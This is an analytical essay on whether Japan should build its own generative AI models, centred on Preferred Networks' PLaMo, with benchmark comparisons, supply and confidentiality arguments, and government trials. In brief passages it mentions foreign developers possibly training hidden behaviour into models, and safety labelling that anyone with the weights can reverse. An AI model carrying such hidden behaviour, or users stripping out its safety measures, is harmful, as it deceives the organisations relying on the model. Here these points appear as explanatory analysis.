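On one slide, Okanohara asks whether there is any point in making generative AI in Japan, and gives four reasons for doubt. Anyone can buy access to the best foreign systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, at a price he considers fairly modest for what they do. People who want their own model can download a strong one for free, such as DeepSeek or Qwen from China or Nemotron from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Building a leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen. The resulting model might still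 be worse than the free ones.

Okanohara gives six reasons for developing AI models in Japan. Japan needs a supply of AI that will continue if foreign companies change their terms. It has to build up know-how, because computers and data alone are not enough to make a model quickly. Some organisations want to run AI on isolated networks so that confidential information never goes abroad. Some users want a model without the bias of a particular state or ideology. Japan also has a "digital deficit", meaning it pays much more for foreign digital services than it earns from selling its own. Finally, a model trained on plenty of Japanese text could preserve varied ways of writing the language and follow Japanese social norms.

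Okanohara divides the world's developers into three groups. American companies lead and mostly keep their models closed. Chinese companies are a few months behind, and publish models that imitate and absorb the American ones. Japan, South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and others are about a year behind, and aim for sovereign AI, in which a country itself controls the data, models, computers and operation. This is a fair rough summary, but American companies publish more models than it suggests, including Nemotron, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

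The most awkward objection for PFN is that foreign open-weight models are free to download and already avoid many of the dangers of a foreign online service. A Japanese organisation that wants to avoid such a service has at least three choices. It can run a foreign open-weight model on its own machines, pay a Japanese company to install a closed model there, or download a Japanese open-weight model.

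### Confidentiality and supply

Okanohara warns that the provider of a closed online model may analyse what users send, and notes that Anthropic has published research based on a large-scale analysis of requests. He also fears that governments could use access to AI as leverage. He cites an American proposal to make countries that buy many AI chips invest in the United States, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the American government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

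The Pentagon example is weaker than it looks, because the US government acted against an American supplier and no foreign customer lost access. It does show that politics can suddenly change which models an organisation may use. Okanohara described the designation as temporary, but an appeals court upheld it in September 2026 and it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

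All three alternatives solve the confidentiality problem. A bank that runs Qwen on a server with no outside connection sends no data to China. A closed Japanese model can also keep the bank's data confidential. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査* ("PFN releases PLaMo 3.1 Prime, with Deep Research that works on closed networks") that the October 2026 version of PFN's flagship, installed on site, can plan an investigation and write a report with sources using only confidential documents.

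Isolated operation therefore requires weights on the customer's machines, but the weights don't have to be Japanese or public. A defence customer might still prefer a Japanese model for fear that a foreign developer had trained hidden behaviour into its model. PFN is seeking work of this kind. Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) ("Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and PFN sign a capital and business alliance") announces a partnership that covers social infrastructure and national security. Customers in those fields can negotiate a contract and have little need for a public download.

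Public weights do more than a Japanese developer to secure an organisation's supply of the model it uses now, though not necessarily of the next one. A downloaded copy, whether of Qwen or PLaMo, keeps working even if the developer goes bankrupt or its government bans exports. A closed model installed on site also keeps working, but normally only until the contract ends, and if the vendor failed, there might be nobody else with the right to improve it.

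Chinese companies could stop publishing new models whenever they liked, and models improve so quickly that an old copy would soon fall behind. Japan would then need developers of its own, whether or not they published their weights. Besides open source release, Open Source Group Japan proposes that Japan keep, maintain and redistribute publicly supported models at home, so that people can go on using them if foreign services stop. PLaMo's Community License gives less security than this proposal would, because PFN can change the terms.

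### Know-how and cost

The know-how argument depends on having a Japanese developer more clearly than the others do. PFE's engineers learned how to choose an architecture, prepare trillions of tokens and keep a long training run stable by building PLaMo-100B. An organisation that installs Qwen learns only how to run and adapt it.

Japanese researchers have nevertheless learned a great deal from foreign weights. In *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* ("Building reasoning language models through continued pretraining"), Naoaki Okazaki (2026) describes the Swallow project, a collaboration between the Institute of Science Tokyo and a public research institute. The project began by adding 16,000 Japanese tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and training the model further on Japanese text. According to Okazaki's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発* ("Research and development of advanced AI models"), it has since adapted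 Qwen3 and gpt-oss, in sizes up to 120 billion parameters, and released the results under the Apache licence. The team also publishes its recipes, training data and experimental results so that other developers can learn from them.

They would learn less from the weights alone, because weights do not show how PFN filtered its data or which methods it tried and abandoned. Technical reports provide some of this information, and in 2024 Okanohara promised to publish know-how along with PLaMo-100B. He also told the education ministry's panel that more people should move between companies and universities. Such moves would spread knowledge even if every model stayed closed.

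Okanohara also cites know-how in his reply on cost, pointing to research suggesting that better training data can cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of tens. At the May 2024 trade fair, he said Japanese companies had a chance because competition depended on more than scale. But foreign developers can use the same methods, and he estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every year. A Japanese developer therefore has to become more efficient just to keep up with what customers can buy or download elsewhere.

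### Where the money goes

Okanohara supports the argument about the digital deficit with a rough breakdown of spending on AI. Out of every 100 yen, about 25 go to the model provider and 75 to cloud computing. The cloud share covers 40 yen for servers, 15 for the cloud company, 10 for electricity, 7 for cooling and power equipment, and 3 for land and buildings. Most of the server money pays for AI chips. Okanohara estimates that only 20 to 30 per cent of the total stays in Japan even if the data centre is there, though he warns that these figures could be far off.

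On these numbers, replacing a foreign model with a Japanese one could keep at most a quarter of the spending in Japan. Downloading Qwen would stop the same payment from going abroad. The deficit is therefore a reason to avoid paid foreign models, but a poor reason to build a Japanese model when free foreign weights are available.

Okanohara's case for Japanese models works better as an argument for Japanese chips. Preferred Networks' *PFN, Rapidus and SAKURA internet Reach Basic Agreement toward Japan-Made AI Infrastructure* describes a plan for the chipmaker Rapidus to manufacture PFN's MN-Core processors and for Sakura Internet to contribute its cloud experience. PFN still depends partly on Nvidia. FinWave Japan reports that PFN used its own chips for only one of the three stages of training PLaMo 3.0 Fin.

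A Japanese model could also reduce the deficit by earning money abroad. Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun in November 2026 that PFN wanted to export Japanese AI products worldwide. In his April talk he suggested that customers might pay more for "coloured" tokens, meaning AI output that they value because a particular country or company produced it. Under an Apache licence, any Japanese data centre could run PLaMo and collect that premium, so this part of his case supports a closed model, or a licence like PFN's that makes large companies pay.

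### Language, norms and bias

Preferred Networks' *Generative AI foundation models* also makes the language argument, saying that most such models come from outside Japan and are not optimised for Japanese language, culture or business practices. A blog post, *Japan's "Japanese Language Shrinkage" Warning, Why Domestic AI Options Now Matter*, reports Okanohara as saying that Japanese can make up as little as 0.5 or even 0.1 per cent of a foreign model's training data, which could reduce generated Japanese to a narrow set of expressions. The post does not say where or when he said this, so the figures are second-hand. It also reports him as saying that Japan need not make everything itself, as long as it has domestic choices in the areas it wants to control.

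Public institutions can supply Japanese text on a scale few companies could match. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* ("Building an LLM faithful to Japanese culture and identity with one of the world's largest sets of high-quality Japanese data") describes 22.9 terabytes of training text from about 38 billion Japanese web pages. NICT prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text, including synthetic data from PFN, and trained a 208-billion-parameter model from scratch. The PLaMo 3 NICT models from its joint research with PFN are much smaller, with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters.

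Japanese developers do not always train their models on a large share of Japanese text. English made up about 88 per cent of the tokens that PFN used to train PLaMo-13B. Swallow trains foreign models on more Japanese text after their original training. Okanohara's slides include no test of whether a model trained on more Japanese writes it with more variety, so the argument is plausible but lacks evidence.

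The answer about bias is in some tension with the answer about norms. A model that follows Japanese social norms is not neutral, and Japanese people disagree about some of those norms. It is easier to defend the claim that Japan should be able to choose how its models treat contested subjects, instead of accepting choices made in California or Beijing.

Public weights would help people hold developers to that. Independent researchers could ask a PLaMo model thousands of questions and know that PFN had not changed it between tests. A ministry could test a closed model on its own machines, but outsiders could not repeat the tests. To trace a bias to its origin, researchers would also need the training data, which PFN describes only in part.

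### PLaMo 3.0 Fin against the free downloads

PFN's finance model, PLaMo 3.0 Fin, is a good test of the objection that a Japanese model may be worse than a free foreign one. FinWave Japan reports the following scores. PFN ran all the tests itself, so the scores are not directly comparable with official leaderboards.

| Model | Japanese finance knowledge | Second finance benchmark (pfmt-bench-fin-ja) | Use of tools for finance |
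|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin (8B) | 55.8 | 8.35 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.1 | 8.53 | 75.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 62.8 | 8.11 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6 | Not given | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.0 | 7.83 | 67.1 |

Qwen, which is about the same size, beat PLaMo on all three. But the first column averages several tasks, and PLaMo scored 14 points higher than Qwen on the one based on the qualification for selling securities in Japan. That task tests knowledge of Japanese rules and practice, where training on Japanese material ought to help most. Ministral, made by the French company Mistral, had the highest average. France is in the group that Okanohara places a year behind, so a country outside the United States and China can evidently make a competitive small model, although Ministral is nearly twice the size of PLaMo.

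On these results, a brokerage that mainly wants answers about Japanese securities rules might choose PLaMo, while one that wants a model to look things up in its databases might do better with Qwen. PLaMo sometimes cannot decide between many tools, and in 5 to 10 of 540 test cases it kept reasoning until it ran out of space and gave no answer. Both firms could keep their data on site, since PLaMo 3.0 Fin needs only one GPU and Qwen is a similar size. Because of the revenue limit, a large brokerage would have to negotiate a contract for PLaMo. Chinese developers, by contrast, generally publish under terms that Open Source Group Japan calls virtually open source.

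A more revealing test would give Qwen the same extra training on financial data, which raised the average score of PFN's base model from 48.0 to 55.8. That gain is nearly twice Qwen's remaining lead, so Qwen might also improve considerably. If the adapted Qwen then matched PLaMo on securities rules, buyers would have little reason to choose PLaMo for its quality, and the case for it would depend on Japanese control.

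PFN's general flagship, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, has a similar problem. According to Akinai, PFN acknowledged that the model scored below every rival PFN compared it with in mathematics, coding and answering questions through web search. Okanohara's objection about poor results therefore still applies, even though PFN reports excellent results in translation.

### Would the best models stay private?

Okanohara also suggested in April that many future models might not become public. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In May, Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) predicted more cautiously, in *最先端AIはなぜ一般提供されないのか* ("Why is the most advanced AI not generally available?"), that the market might divide into AI for everyone and AI with limits on who could use it and for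 what.

So far, events fit Tanabe's version better. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers could therefore buy access to the model within two months of Okanohara's talk, but not to its full ability for every task. This release weakens his main example, but one release cannot refute a forecast about many models.

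The Japanese word on his slide, 非公開 ("not public"), can refer to access or to weights. Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 without publishing its weights, so Japanese users still face the risks he described, including a sudden change of terms. A Japanese model would be only a partial remedy. If Japan is a year behind, PLaMo could not replace Mythos for finding software flaws, but it could keep translation and routine office work going.

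### Partners and public customers

Preferred Networks (PFN) announced that it had signed a basic agreement with Sakura Internet and NICT on 18 September 2025 to build an "ecosystem" for safe Japanese generative AI in harmony with Japanese society. Published weights make this work available to universities and small companies that have no agreement with any of the three. NICT does not depend on PFN. NICT (2026) also announced joint research on safety with another Japanese developer, SB Intuitions, citing growing demand for AI that reflects Japanese law and ethical values.

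The government is both a customer and a supporter. Preferred Networks explained in *PFN's PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan's Government AI Project "Gennai"* (2025) that PLaMo Translate needs relatively little computing power, so the government can run it on its own machines and translate highly confidential documents. The Digital Agency said it wanted models suited to the wording of government documents and hoped official use would help developers improve them. The agency did not mention public weights as a reason for its choice.

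In 2026 the Digital Agency went further with a pilot for 180,000 government employees, described in *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, using models from five Japanese companies. Three of the models, NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PFN's PLaMo 2.0 Prime, were to run on Sakura's cloud. From September to November, employees would see answers from different models without knowing which model wrote each one, and choose the answer they preferred. The comparison includes models the government already used, so it could show whether employees find the Japanese ones good enough.

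The agency also says it wants to use government purchasing to create steady demand for domestic AI. PFN's place in the trial shows that a company can benefit from that demand with a closed model. Open Source Group Japan's proposal would change this, because it covers models that public bodies buy as well as those they fund. Under such a rule, PFN would have to publish Prime on open source terms or give up selling it to the government.

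### Misuse of public weights

Okanohara is not known to have said publicly how PFN should weigh the risk that criminals will misuse its published weights. His closest known statement is a 2024 promise to release PLaMo-100B after checking its safety, but he did not say which dangers the checks would cover. In the same March talk, he mentioned labelling harmful text during training and then leaving the label out when the model writes. This may make ordinary answers safer, but anyone with the weights could put the label back.

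His April 2026 slides list risks that had become visible over the previous year, including providers reading conversations, military use of AI and biased foreign models. Misuse of open weights is not among them. He also called OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, convenient but very dangerous, because an agent uses any data it can reach, confidential or not.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

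Attackers have little reason to choose PLaMo for writing malicious code, given PFN's own coding results. A translation model that works offline in 53 languages seems more likely to be misused, for example to write fraudulent messages in natural Japanese. PFN's licence prohibits criminal use, but PFN can do little to enforce that against offline users. If it sells a closed model, it at least knows its customers and can suspend accounts on its own service. The revenue limit doesn't help, since fraudsters are unlikely to register.
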